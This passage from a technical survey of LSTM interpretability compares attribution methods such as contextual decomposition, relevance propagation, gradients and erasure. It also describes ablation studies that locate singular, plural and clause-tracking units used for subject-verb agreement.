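The sum treats the gates as fixed numbers, but the inputs help set them. In the invented quotation unit from the first section, the closing mark lowers the forget gate to 0.007, which cuts the cell value from 0.969 to 0.006. The closing mark writes nothing to the cell, so its share is exactly zero, and the whole remaining 0.006 is attributed to the opening mark. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the input that caused the largest drop in the unit's value.

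The sum can also assign a share of the unit's value to the wrong word. The input gate and the candidate value depend on the previous hidden state, so an earlier word may determine the size, or even the sign, of what a unit writes at a later one. In the version of the unit for straight quotation marks, the unit writes almost nothing at the closing mark only because it is already on. Networks with several layers add to the problem because the input to an upper layer is the hidden state of the layer below, which already mixes information from several words.

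### Word scores and phrase rules

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the sum to score words in a text classifier. They compared two scores for word j:

```
difference score    = exp( w · [o_T × (tanh(c_j) − tanh(c_(j−1)))] )
decomposition score = exp( w · [o_T × (tanh(s_j) − tanh(s_(j−1)))] )
```

Here w holds the output weights for one class, o_T is the output gate at the last word, and s_j is the sum of the first j words' shares of the final cell value. Under either definition, the product of all the words' scores is exp(w · h_T), which determines the probability of the class. A word with a score of 1 has no effect.

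In the three-word example, the differences in tanh(c) are 0.664, −0.079 and 0.241, while the differences in tanh(s) are 0.594, −0.032 and 0.264. The second word scores lower on the tanh(c) measure because that measure also includes the loss from the word's own forget gate. The closing quotation mark scores −0.74 on the tanh(c) measure and 0 on the tanh(s) measure. The tanh(c) measure therefore detects words that erase stored values, but it ignores how later words change what an earlier word wrote. Murdoch and Szlam found it much noisier in practice.

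To extract rules, they looked for runs of words with scores above 1.1 and ranked these phrases by how strongly they favoured one class on average. A simple classifier then goes down the list and returns the class of the first phrase that occurs in the text. They tested it on Yelp reviews, on the SST film reviews, and on WikiMovies, a set of questions about films with answers in Wikipedia articles. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

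| Classifier | Yelp | SST | WikiMovies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from decomposition scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from difference scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

Accounting for later forget gates helped on Yelp and WikiMovies but not on SST, where the texts are short and there is less time to forget. The rules fail where context matters. One negative review said a film "gets the job done" as a sleepy afternoon rental. The LSTM classified the review correctly, but the rule for that phrase returned the wrong class.

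### Contextual decomposition

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, a method that handles the gates directly. It splits each cell value into a part p that comes from a chosen word or phrase and a part r that comes from everything else, and carries both parts forward through the network.

To do this, it has to split the gates and the candidate value as well, although σ and tanh are not additive. The method adds the terms inside the function in every possible order and averages how much each term changes the result. With two terms, the part of tanh(y1 + y2) due to y1 is

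```
½ × [tanh(y1) + tanh(y1 + y2) − tanh(y2)]
```

This is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. Once each gate is a sum of parts from the bias (b), the phrase (p) and the rest (r), multiplying out the cell update gives a list of products, and the analyst decides which of them belong to the phrase. Contextual decomposition excludes every product that involves the rest:

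```
p_t = (f_b + f_p) × p_(t−1) + (i_b + i_p) × g_p + i_p × g_b
```

For the quotation unit, we can take the opening mark as the phrase. If the bias comes first in the ordering, as Murdoch and colleagues recommend, the forget gate's value of 0.007 at the closing mark splits into 0.993 from the bias and −0.987 from the closing mark. The opening mark's part of the unit's value is then 0.993 × 0.969 = 0.96, and the rest has −0.96. So the method gives the opening mark a large positive part even though the unit is now almost empty. This is an odd description of what the unit currently holds, but a reasonable estimate of what the opening mark would have contributed if no later character had interfered.

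In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored the sentiment of "my favorite" as strongly positive and that of "used to be" as strongly negative. The other four methods that Murdoch and colleagues tried scored "favorite" as neutral or negative, because the phrase as a whole is negative.

The method can also measure an interaction by subtracting the scores of a phrase's parts from the score of the whole phrase. Murdoch and colleagues did this for negations in SST. The interaction scores clearly separated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" from those such as "isn't very interesting". Scores from deleting words separated them less well, and many were near zero.

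The split is approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) builds a measure of word interactions on contextual decomposition and notes that the measure doesn't capture errors in dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

### Singular and masculine as defaults

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalised the method by letting the analyst choose which products to include. They point out that a verb's form may depend only on its subject, while the words in between determine when the network needs that information. If the phrase loses everything that other words' gates let through, it loses much of its real effect. Their main version therefore adds the products in which the rest acts only as a gate:

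```
p_t = f × p_(t−1) + i × g_p + i_p × g_b     (plus i_b × g_b at steps inside the phrase)
```

In the quotation unit, the opening mark's part is now 0.007 × 0.969 = 0.006, the same as in the simple sum. The closing mark's part is still zero.

Jumelet and colleagues applied this to a language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. They compared the scores of the singular and plural forms of a verb, first with the full model and then with only selected parts of its final state. The figures are percentages of sentences in which the correct form had the higher score:

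| Sentences | Full model | Subject only | Biases only | Subject without biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, singular subject | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural subject | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, plural noun in between | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, singular noun in between | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

With biases alone, the model strongly prefers singular verbs. A plural subject contributes enough to overcome this preference, while a singular subject contributes less, so the model partly relies on its default. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning. It is relevant to the search for units that hold grammatical number, because a unit may need to signal only the plural.

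Pronouns showed a similar asymmetry. When a sentence mentioned a man and a woman, the model preferred "he" 58.6 per cent of the time if the man was the subject and 37.0 per cent if the woman was. With two women, it preferred "he" only 1.2 per cent of the time, but with two people in stereotypically female jobs, it preferred "he" 84.6 per cent of the time. The contributions from biases alone favoured "he" in every sentence. The output layer also favours "he", with a bias of 7.75 compared with 6.09 for "she", and this difference alone multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" by about 5.

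Word frequency doesn't explain both defaults. "He" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text, but the plural forms of the tested verbs were more than five times as common as the singular forms.

How much of the singular default is attributed to the biases depends on the method. When Jumelet and colleagues put the bias first in every ordering, accuracy for simple singular sentences without biases was 7.7 per cent instead of 69.7, though the direction of the asymmetry stayed the same. Subtracting one fixed vector from every input embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) and adjusting the biases to compensate also moves credit between words and biases, without changing any predictions. The preference for singular verbs when evidence is weak is therefore better established than its location in the biases.

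### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards. It starts with a number to explain, usually the score of a class, and passes it down through the network in shares until it reaches the inputs. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) extended it to LSTMs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*. They used two rules:

```
weighted sum z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j:    R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε × sign(z_j))
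product z = gate × source:                R_gate = 0,  R_source = R_z
```

R is relevance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. In a weighted sum, each term receives relevance in proportion to its size. When a gate multiplies another value, the gate receives no relevance. Arras and colleagues reason that the gate has already had its effect by determining the size of the product, and therefore how much relevance the product receives.

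LRP can explain a unit by starting from its cell value instead of a class score. At each step, the previous cell value receives the fraction f × c_(t−1) / c_t of the relevance, and the new write receives i × g / c_t. In the three-word example, this again gives 0.684, −0.0475 and 0.54. Unlike the simple sum, LRP then divides each write between the current word and the previous hidden state, and continues back to the earliest word. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) notes that the relevance of a group of units is the sum of its members' relevance, so an analyst can also measure how much of a prediction passes through a chosen set of units.

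Relevance shrinks at each forget gate as it passes back along the cell, so it fades as described above. It also has the same problem with gates, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) show in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They trained a simplified LSTM, without forget or output gates, to predict the final reward in a game where an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The network stored the moneybag in memory and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter. When gates received no relevance, all the credit went to the coins. When the gate received half the relevance, or a share proportional to its size, the moneybag also received credit.

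Those alternative rules performed so badly in tests on standard LSTMs that *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also adopted the zero rule for gates.

### Gradients and erasure

A gradient measures how much the unit would change if an input changed very slightly. It includes effects through the gates, because those also respond to small changes. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, computed the gradient of every cell value with respect to every component of the word embedding τ steps earlier:

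```
G_τ = average over t of  ∂c_t / ∂x_(t−τ)
```

They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in the embedding that most influence the cell state. Each direction has a singular value that measures its strength.

In a language model with 256 units, trained on 900,000 words of news text, the singular values fell sharply over about the first five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. The remaining influence was more selective, with the strongest direction making up a growing share of the total as the delay increased. Pronouns had the most influence when the network read them, with a largest singular value of 1.95, compared with 1.66 for nouns and 1.44 for adverbs. The difference between singular and plural nouns mattered mostly over short distances but still had a slight effect over longer ones.

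These are averages over a whole text, so if a word pushes a unit up in some contexts and down in others, the gradients cancel and the unit's memory looks weaker than it is. In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin train decoders to recover earlier inputs from the state instead of using gradients. Like any probe, such a decoder can find information that the network never uses.

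Gradients also become tiny when a gate is almost fully open or shut. In the quotation unit, multiplying the gradient for the closing mark by its input value of 1 gives an estimated effect of −0.064. But replacing the mark with an ordinary character would leave the cell at 0.962 instead of 0.006, so the mark's actual effect is −0.956.

Erasure measures that actual effect. The analyst runs the network twice, once with the original text and once with a word's embedding set to zero, and takes the difference:

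```
effect of word t = value(x) − value(x with x_t = 0)
```

Altering a word and rerunning the network captures every route from that word to the unit, including those through gates. It needs an extra run for every word, and the altered text may be unlike anything in the training data. Like ablation, it can also miss redundant causes, such as two words that are each enough to switch a unit on.

### Dividing up "not good"

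In an invented example, a sentiment unit's input gate is 1 at sentiment words and 0 elsewhere. Another unit's hidden value, *n*, is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise. At the word "good", the sentiment unit's candidate value is tanh(1 − 2*n*), so the unit adds tanh(1) = 0.76 to its cell for "good" alone and tanh(−1) = −0.76 for "not good".

LRP starts from −0.76 and divides it in proportion to the two terms inside the tanh, 1 and −2, which add up to −1. "Good" receives 0.76 and "not" receives −1.52. Under erasure, removing "not" changes the value from −0.76 to 0.76, so its effect is also −1.52. But if "good" is removed, the input gate never opens and the value stays at 0, so the effect of "good" is −0.76.

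The two methods agree about "not" and disagree about the sign of "good". LRP takes the open gate as given and measures only which way "good" pushes the candidate. Erasure also counts the fact that "good" opened the gate, without which "not" would have had no effect on this unit. The other methods give further answers:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over steps | 0 | −0.76 | not measured |
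| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 0.48 | −1.24 |
| Generalised decomposition | −1.24 | 0.48 | included in "not" |
| LRP | −1.52 | 0.76 | not measured |
| Erasure | −1.52 | −0.76 | not measured |

All the rows except erasure add up to −0.76.

Trained networks show the same disagreement. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) applied LRP to 213 two-word phrases that paired a negation with a positive word and that a sentiment classifier had labeled negative. Relevance for the negative class averaged 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word, so the positive word counted against the negative classification. The paper used the negations "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor", which the network handled more consistently than others. By contrast, erasure and other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative in Murdoch and colleagues'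 example.

For "not bad", the invented unit writes tanh(−1 − 2) = −0.995, which is more negative than for "bad" alone. The trained classifier had a similar weakness. It classified 81 per cent of negated negative words as negative and another 18 per cent as very negative. But the 2017 study by Arras and colleagues found that, in full sentences, the relevance of "not" for the negative class was positive before words such as "funny" and negative before words such as "horrible", so the classifier doesn't simply subtract something at every negation.

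### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the network computes. Plausible scores are weak evidence of this, because a network can reach the right answer for unexpected reasons. Murdoch and colleagues compared word scores from an LSTM with the coefficients of a logistic regression on the same SST reviews. The correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input), and 0.51 for erasure. On Yelp, the older decomposition by Murdoch and Szlam had the highest correlation, 0.56, compared with 0.52 for contextual decomposition.

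They also tested whether scores separate positive from negative phrases whose sentiment differs from that of the whole review. On a scale from 0 to 1, contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradients 0.61, erasure 0.58 and the older decomposition 0.

Arras, Osman and colleagues object to using a logistic regression as the standard because, unlike the LSTM, it ignores word order. They instead built two tasks with known answers. A network reads a list of numbers, two of which are marked by their position in the input vector, and outputs either the sum of those two or the first minus the second. An LSTM with a single unit and 17 parameters can solve either task. They trained 50 such networks for each task.

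On addition, LRP, contextual decomposition, erasure and gradient times input all had correlations above 0.999 with both numbers. On subtraction, the correlations should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second:

| Method | First number | Second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, gates get zero | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
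| Erasure | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |
| LRP, gates get half | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |

Subtraction requires the network to remember which number came first, so it has to use its gates. Arras and colleagues suggest that erasure fails because the network was never given a list with only one marked number, and that contextual decomposition fails because its split becomes inaccurate when gates saturate. LRP succeeds, but *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports that its results got worse with more units, perhaps because the larger networks also store the numbers through their gates.

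Their other test removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences. If the scores are right, removing the words that most support the correct class should hurt a correct classification, and removing the words that most oppose it should help to repair a wrong one. On this scale, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of choosing words by erasure, measured in probabilities:

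| Method | Removing supporting words | Removing opposing words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, gates get zero | 97 | 49 |
| Erasure, measured in class scores | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, gates get half | −3 | 3 |

The test favours erasure because both work by removing words. Contextual decomposition does well here but fails at subtraction, and gradient times input does the reverse. A method that passes one test may therefore be unreliable on another task.

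These tests all concern a network's output. For a single unit, an analyst could remove the words with the largest shares and check whether the unit's value changes more than it does after removing random words. In the quotation unit, this would reveal the simple sum's error, because removing the closing mark changes the value by almost 1 even though the sum gives it a share of zero.

### Testing a unit with artificial signals

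Attribution explains a unit's value on a particular text. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2018) instead describes a unit's general behaviour. The method isolates the unit with its own input and recurrent weights, then tests it much as an engineer tests a circuit, by feeding it either a step, which jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, or a sine wave.

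They measure how far the output moves in response to the step and how long it takes to settle near its final value. They also measure the size and frequency of the response to the sine wave and its correlation with the input.

Settling time depends on the forget gate. If the gate is constant and the unit writes the same amount at every step, the cell value gets within 10 per cent of its final level after about 22 steps with a gate of 0.9 and about 229 steps with a gate of 0.99. A single write fades to 10 per cent of its original size over the same number of steps.

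Hasani and colleagues trained a network with 64 units to recognise handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, presented one at a time. They sorted the units by settling time and found about 20 fast ones and 10 slow ones. When the network read an image of a 6, the fast units reacted to changes almost immediately and the slow ones later, as expected from the isolated tests. About half the units rose in response to the step input and half fell, as expected, because the sign of a unit's value is arbitrary.

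The method needs no labels and works on signals that people can't read. But an isolated unit no longer receives the hidden values of the rest of the layer, which can open and close its gates, so a unit that holds a value for hundreds of steps on its own may lose it within a few steps in the full network. Choosing a test signal is also harder for text, where the input is a vector with dozens or hundreds of components and "from 0 to 1" has no obvious meaning.

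### Finding faults in a quantum error decoder

Attribution still has practical uses for LSTMs. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) applied it to a network that helps correct errors in a simulated quantum computer. The computer stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones and repeatedly runs checks that reveal some information about errors. Two LSTM layers process the results of each round of checks, and further layers predict whether the logical qubit has flipped.

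Bödeker and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the check results. Shapley values use the same averaging over orders as contextual decomposition, but apply it to the inputs of the whole network instead of the terms inside one function. Calculating them exactly for n inputs requires the network's output on 2^n subsets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs, so Bödeker and colleagues used an approximation.

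Some of the checks are "flags", which indicate that a single fault may have spread to several qubits. The researchers repeated the analysis during training and found that the network first learned simple corrections that fail for such faults, and later learned to combine the flags with the other checks. The analysis also revealed faulty processing, which they attribute to overfitting, and they used this finding to improve the network's design.

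The Shapley values explain the final prediction, so they don't show which LSTM units store a flag between rounds. An analyst could investigate that by calculating Shapley values for a unit's cell value instead of the network's output.

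## Removing units to find what the network uses: grammatical agreement

Attribution shows which inputs set a unit's value, but the network may not use that value. Ablation tests whether it does by removing the unit and measuring what changes. Lakretz and colleagues used ablation in one of the most detailed studies of single units in an LSTM. They examined how a language model predicts "greets" in "the boy near the cars greets", where the verb must be singular even though the nearest noun is plural.

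### Choices in an ablation test

The analyst first has to choose a replacement for the unit's own value. Suppose a unit has a hidden value of −0.8 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one, and the output layer multiplies it by −5 and adds the result to the score of a singular verb. If half the subjects are singular, the unit's average value is −0.4. The unit then adds the following amounts to the singular verb's score:

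| Value used | Singular subject | Plural subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The unit's own | 4 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |
| Taken from the same sentence with the other subject | 0 | 4 |

Setting this unit to zero makes it look relevant only to singular subjects. Setting it to its average affects plural subjects too, because the unit then gives false evidence for a singular verb. If a unit takes the values −0.8 and 0.8 equally often, its average is zero, so the two methods are the same.

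Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a study of transformers, use both the average and the swap. They start from a gap G, the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences:

```
necessity   = (G − G_average) / G
sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)
```

G_other is the gap between the same two verb forms when the intact network reads the sentence with the other subject. For the final set of components, averaging reduced the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so the set's necessity was 78 per cent. Swapping took the gap to −2.29, and G_other was −3.48, so its sufficiency was 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent. "Sufficient" means something different here than it did for the sentiment unit, because the rest of the network stays in place.

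The analyst must also choose whether to zero the unit's cell value, c, or its hidden value, h. The choice makes no difference if the analyst zeroes the unit at every step, because other units and the output layer receive only h, and h is zero whenever c is. It matters when the analyst intervenes at only one step. Zeroing h removes the unit's output for that step, but the cell keeps its content and can output it at the next step. Zeroing c erases the content, which is then lost unless the unit writes it again.

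In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) object that the usual ablation clears a unit at all time steps, so it can't show when the network needs the unit. Zeroing the unit's h only at the word before the verb would test its direct contribution to the prediction, while zeroing it only at earlier words would test its contribution through other units.

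Removing one unit at a time can miss a feature that several units carry. Suppose three units each add 2 to the correct verb's lead over the wrong one, and the rest of the network favours the wrong verb by 1. The lead is 5 with all three units, 3 with two, 1 with one and −1 with none. Accuracy stays perfect until all three are removed, so a single-unit search would miss them if it counted correct answers but would detect each one if it measured the lead. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes such a case in a transformer, where a group of six neurons affects predictions after the article "an". Removing any one of the six does almost no damage, but removing several starts to disrupt the prediction.

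Testing every group of units is not feasible, because 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples. The usual shortcut is to rank the units by how much removing each one alone hurts performance, then remove the top two, the top three and so on. This works when units can only partly replace each other. If two units could fully replace each other, both would rank near the bottom and the shortcut would miss them.

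Removing a group of units may also do damage simply because the group is large, so the analyst needs to compare the result with that of removing random groups of the same size. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) did this for large language models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Removing the 0.5 per cent of units they had selected for their response to grammar lowered performance by an average of 5.34 per cent, compared with 0.97 per cent for random units. When they removed 5 per cent of the units, the figures were 15.17 and 12.72 per cent. The larger removal gives much less evidence about the selected units, because removing random units does almost as much damage.

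Removing a group of units can have a larger effect than removing random groups even if the group isn't specific to the feature. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) removed components that respond to ungrammatical sentences. This raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random components did, but the effect on grammatical sentences was often about as large.

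Even when removing a unit has a specific effect, that effect doesn't show what the unit does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform and predicting when and where removing it should matter. They also warn that the rest of a system responds to the damage. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, yet the birds recover their song after a permanent lesion to the same region. An LSTM with fixed weights can't relearn in this way, but removing one unit still changes the inputs to its other units.

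### Sentences that differ in one respect

Lakretz and colleagues studied an English language model with two layers of 650 units, the same model that Jumelet and colleagues later decomposed. It had received no special training on agreement. Lakretz and colleagues tested it on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under study. For example, "the boy near the cars" and "the boys near the cars" differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, so any difference in the predicted verb must come from that.

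They built seven types of sentence from short lists, including 20 nouns, 15 verbs and 10 adverbs, and chose the words so that no combination would be nonsensical. The simplest type has nothing between subject and verb. Others insert one or more adverbs, a name ("near Pat") or a second noun ("near the car"). When there is a second noun, its number varies independently of the subject's, which gives four conditions. Each condition has 600 sentences. An intervening noun whose number differs from the subject's is usually called an attractor, because it tends to attract the wrong verb form. (The word has nothing to do with the attractors of dynamical systems.)

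Before each test sentence, the network read the same three unrelated sentences, so it didn't start from a state of zeros. It then read the test sentence up to the word before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues counted its prediction as correct if it gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one, so random guessing would be correct half the time.

### Two units out of 1,300

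They removed each unit in turn by fixing its activation at zero throughout the sentence. Two units in the second layer stood out, numbers 776 and 988. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent:

| Sentence type | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
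| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |

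Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only on sentences with a plural subject, and removing unit 988 lowers it only on those with a singular subject. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. No other unit's removal consistently brought accuracy near chance when the noun between the subject and verb differed from the subject in number.

The effects of removing these two units are too large to be due to chance, even for the most extreme of 1,300 units. With 600 sentences, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points, while removing unit 776 lowers accuracy by up to 44 points and removing unit 988 lowers it by up to 37. Lakretz and colleagues also report that their key findings held in networks trained from other random starting weights and with other settings.

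The clear division between singular and plural units depends partly on replacing their values with zero. Each unit moves away from zero mainly when the subject has the number that unit tracks, so zeroing it after a subject of the other number changes little. Replacing its value with the average might well have affected sentences with either kind of subject, as in the invented example.

The results were different on ordinary text. On an existing set of test sentences taken from a corpus, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 per cent, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to use constructed sentences, since the corpus mixes many sentence types and can hide the effect of a unit that matters in only some of them. The result also shows that a unit can be decisive in a constructed test but make little difference to average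 performance.

The intact network made more mistakes on "the boy near the cars" than on "the boys near the car". Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the network defaults to the plural because plural verb forms are more common in English. But Jumelet and colleagues found that this network's biases favour singular verbs. The errors could instead come from "cars", if a plural noun sends a stronger signal than a singular one.

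### The gates between subject and verb

A unit that tracks whether the subject is singular or plural has to store this information when the network reads the subject, keep it through any other nouns, and output it just before the verb. Lakretz and colleagues first worked out which gate values this would require, then plotted the two units' actual gate values, averaged over all the sentences in each condition. The actual values closely matched the required ones.

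When the network reads the subject, each unit's forget gate drops, which clears the old content. The input gate opens in the singular unit if the subject is singular, and in the plural unit if it is plural. Over the following words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, so a second noun can't overwrite the subject's number. Both units store their number as a negative value.

An invented singular unit with this pattern shows the arithmetic. Before "boy", its cell value is 0.

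| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| boy | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.90 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.40 | −0.90 | −1.24 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.22 |
| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.90 | −1.18 |

The candidate value at "cars" is strongly positive, but the input gate is nearly closed, so only 2 per cent of that value enters the cell. If the gate had been at 0.95 there, the cell value would have risen to −0.34, and the cell would have lost most of its evidence for a singular subject.

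The real units' input gates also don't close completely until one word after the subject, like the half-open gate at "near". Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns. In "the law students", the verb agrees with the second noun, so a gate that closed right after "law" would keep the wrong number. The delay is also consistent with the singular unit's cell value, which is below −1 by the time the verb is due. A single write can't produce that value, because the input gate and the candidate are both less than 1 in absolute value.

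Finally, the output layer must treat the two verb forms differently. Because the stored value is negative, a unit that signals "singular" needs negative weights to singular verbs to make them more probable. The weights from both number units to the verbs in the test sentences formed separate clusters for singular and plural forms, with the expected signs. The weights from two arbitrary units did not separate.

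### Units that follow the last noun

Removing unit 776 or 988 did no harm when the subject stood right next to the verb, so something else must carry number over short distances. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read number from the network's cell values at the subject, leaving out the two number units, and then applied the same probe at every later word. Reusing one probe tests whether the code for number stays the same across words, since a new probe for each word could succeed even if the code changed completely.

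The two nouns in each test sentence differed in number. The probe's AUC stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and fell to about zero around the second noun, where the probe got nearly every comparison backwards. The units still signalled number in the same way, but for "cars" instead of "boy". Probes trained on unit 776 or unit 988 alone stayed accurate throughout.

Ten units in the second layer each behaved this way. Their weights to singular and plural verbs also formed separate clusters. Lakretz and colleagues call these ten short-range units and call 776 and 988 long-range units. Removing all ten short-range units reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing a random group of ten units did (1,000 random groups tested, p < 0.01).

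In "the boy near the cars", the two kinds of unit therefore send conflicting signals at the verb. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units caused those errors, but they did not measure this. One could test it directly by removing the short-range units in sentences with a conflicting noun and seeing whether accuracy rises above 87.2 per cent.

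### A unit that spans the clause

The number units can keep the subject's number only if something closes their input gates at the right time. Lakretz and colleagues guessed that other units follow the structure of the sentence and control those gates. They looked for these units using their regression on syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a word.

They selected the units whose regression weights were more than three standard deviations from the average, removed them together, and compared the damage with that from removing each of 1,000 random groups of the same size. For singular subjects followed by plural nouns, the damage was clearly greater than expected by chance (p < 0.001, or 0.011 with an added adverb). For plural subjects followed by singular nouns, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.052 and 0.034). On the corpus sentences, p was 0.024.

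In one of these units, number 1150, the cell value rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply just after the verb. This also happens when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and in longer sentences with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs. A unit that reacted to any verb would drop too early in these sentences, so 1150 seems to follow the main clause. The other selected units have no easily interpretable pattern.

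Lakretz and colleagues then looked up the recurrent weights from 1150 to the gates of the two number units. They multiplied each weight by the largest hidden value of the sending unit, so that a large weight from a nearly silent unit wouldn't count for much. The table gives the number of standard deviations by which the connections from 1150 differ from the average:

| Receiving unit | Forget gate | Input gate |
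| --- | --- | --- |
| 776 (plural) | 8.1 | −16.2 |
| 988 (singular) | 11.2 | −7.2 |

The most extreme of 650 values drawn from a bell curve would typically be about 3 standard deviations from the average, so these connections are very unusual.

Their signs also fit the explanation. Suppose unit 1150 has a hidden value of 0.8 during the clause and −0.8 at its end. Its weight is 5 to the number unit's forget gate and −5 to its input gate, and the other inputs to each gate add to 1. During the clause, the forget gate is σ(1 + 4) = 0.993 and the input gate is σ(1 − 4) = 0.047, so the number unit keeps its content. At the end of the clause, the two gate values swap, and the number unit can store the number of a new subject.

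When active, each of the two number units also pushes the other's input and forget gates towards closing, because the weights between them are positive and both units store their number as a negative value. This makes the output layer less likely to receive signals for singular and plural at the same time.

### What supports the circuit and what is missing

Each part of this account could have failed independently. The depth regression used different sentences from the agreement tests and no information about verb forms, yet it led to a unit with exceptional weights to the two units found by ablation. The gate recordings, output weights and ablation results also agree on which of those two units handles singular and which handles plural. Together, these results are far stronger evidence that the network uses these units for agreement than a correlation between a unit's activity and plural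 subjects would be.

Lu and colleagues support part of the account with a different method. They took the midpoint between the embeddings of a noun's singular and plural forms as a neutral version of the noun, and used gradients to calculate how moving from the neutral version to the real one affects the verb's score. The chain rule splits this effect among all the routes through the network's gates and units. Most of the effect followed one route, which passes through the same two number units. An attractor added an influence in the opposite direction without weakening the subject's influence on this route, and the wrong verb scored higher when the attractor's influence was larger. This is compatible with the suggestion that errors come from a competing signal and not from losing the subject's number.

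The main gap in the evidence concerns unit 1150. If it alone controlled the gates of the number units, 776 and 988, removing it should let "cars" overwrite "boy" and damage agreement about as much as removing those units does. But in the single-unit search, only removing 776 or 988 had such an effect. Other units presumably help control the gates, which would also explain why removing the syntax units as a group did measurable harm. Lakretz and colleagues inferred 1150's effect on the gates from the weights. A more direct test would clamp 1150 at a low value in the middle of a clause, record the gates of 776 and 988, and check whether the second noun overwrites the first.

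The account also doesn't explain how unit 1150 detects that a clause is still open, how the information that a noun is singular passes from the first layer to the second, or how the input gates distinguish a subject from other nouns before 1150 has become active. The agreement tests left out subjects with relative clauses, where the network must also handle a second verb with its own subject.

### The same search in Italian

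*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* repeats the search in 20 Italian language models of the same size. The researchers trained 19 of them, each from different random starting weights. Singular and plural verb forms are closer in frequency in Italian than in English, because Italian does not have one distinct singular form among otherwise identical forms.

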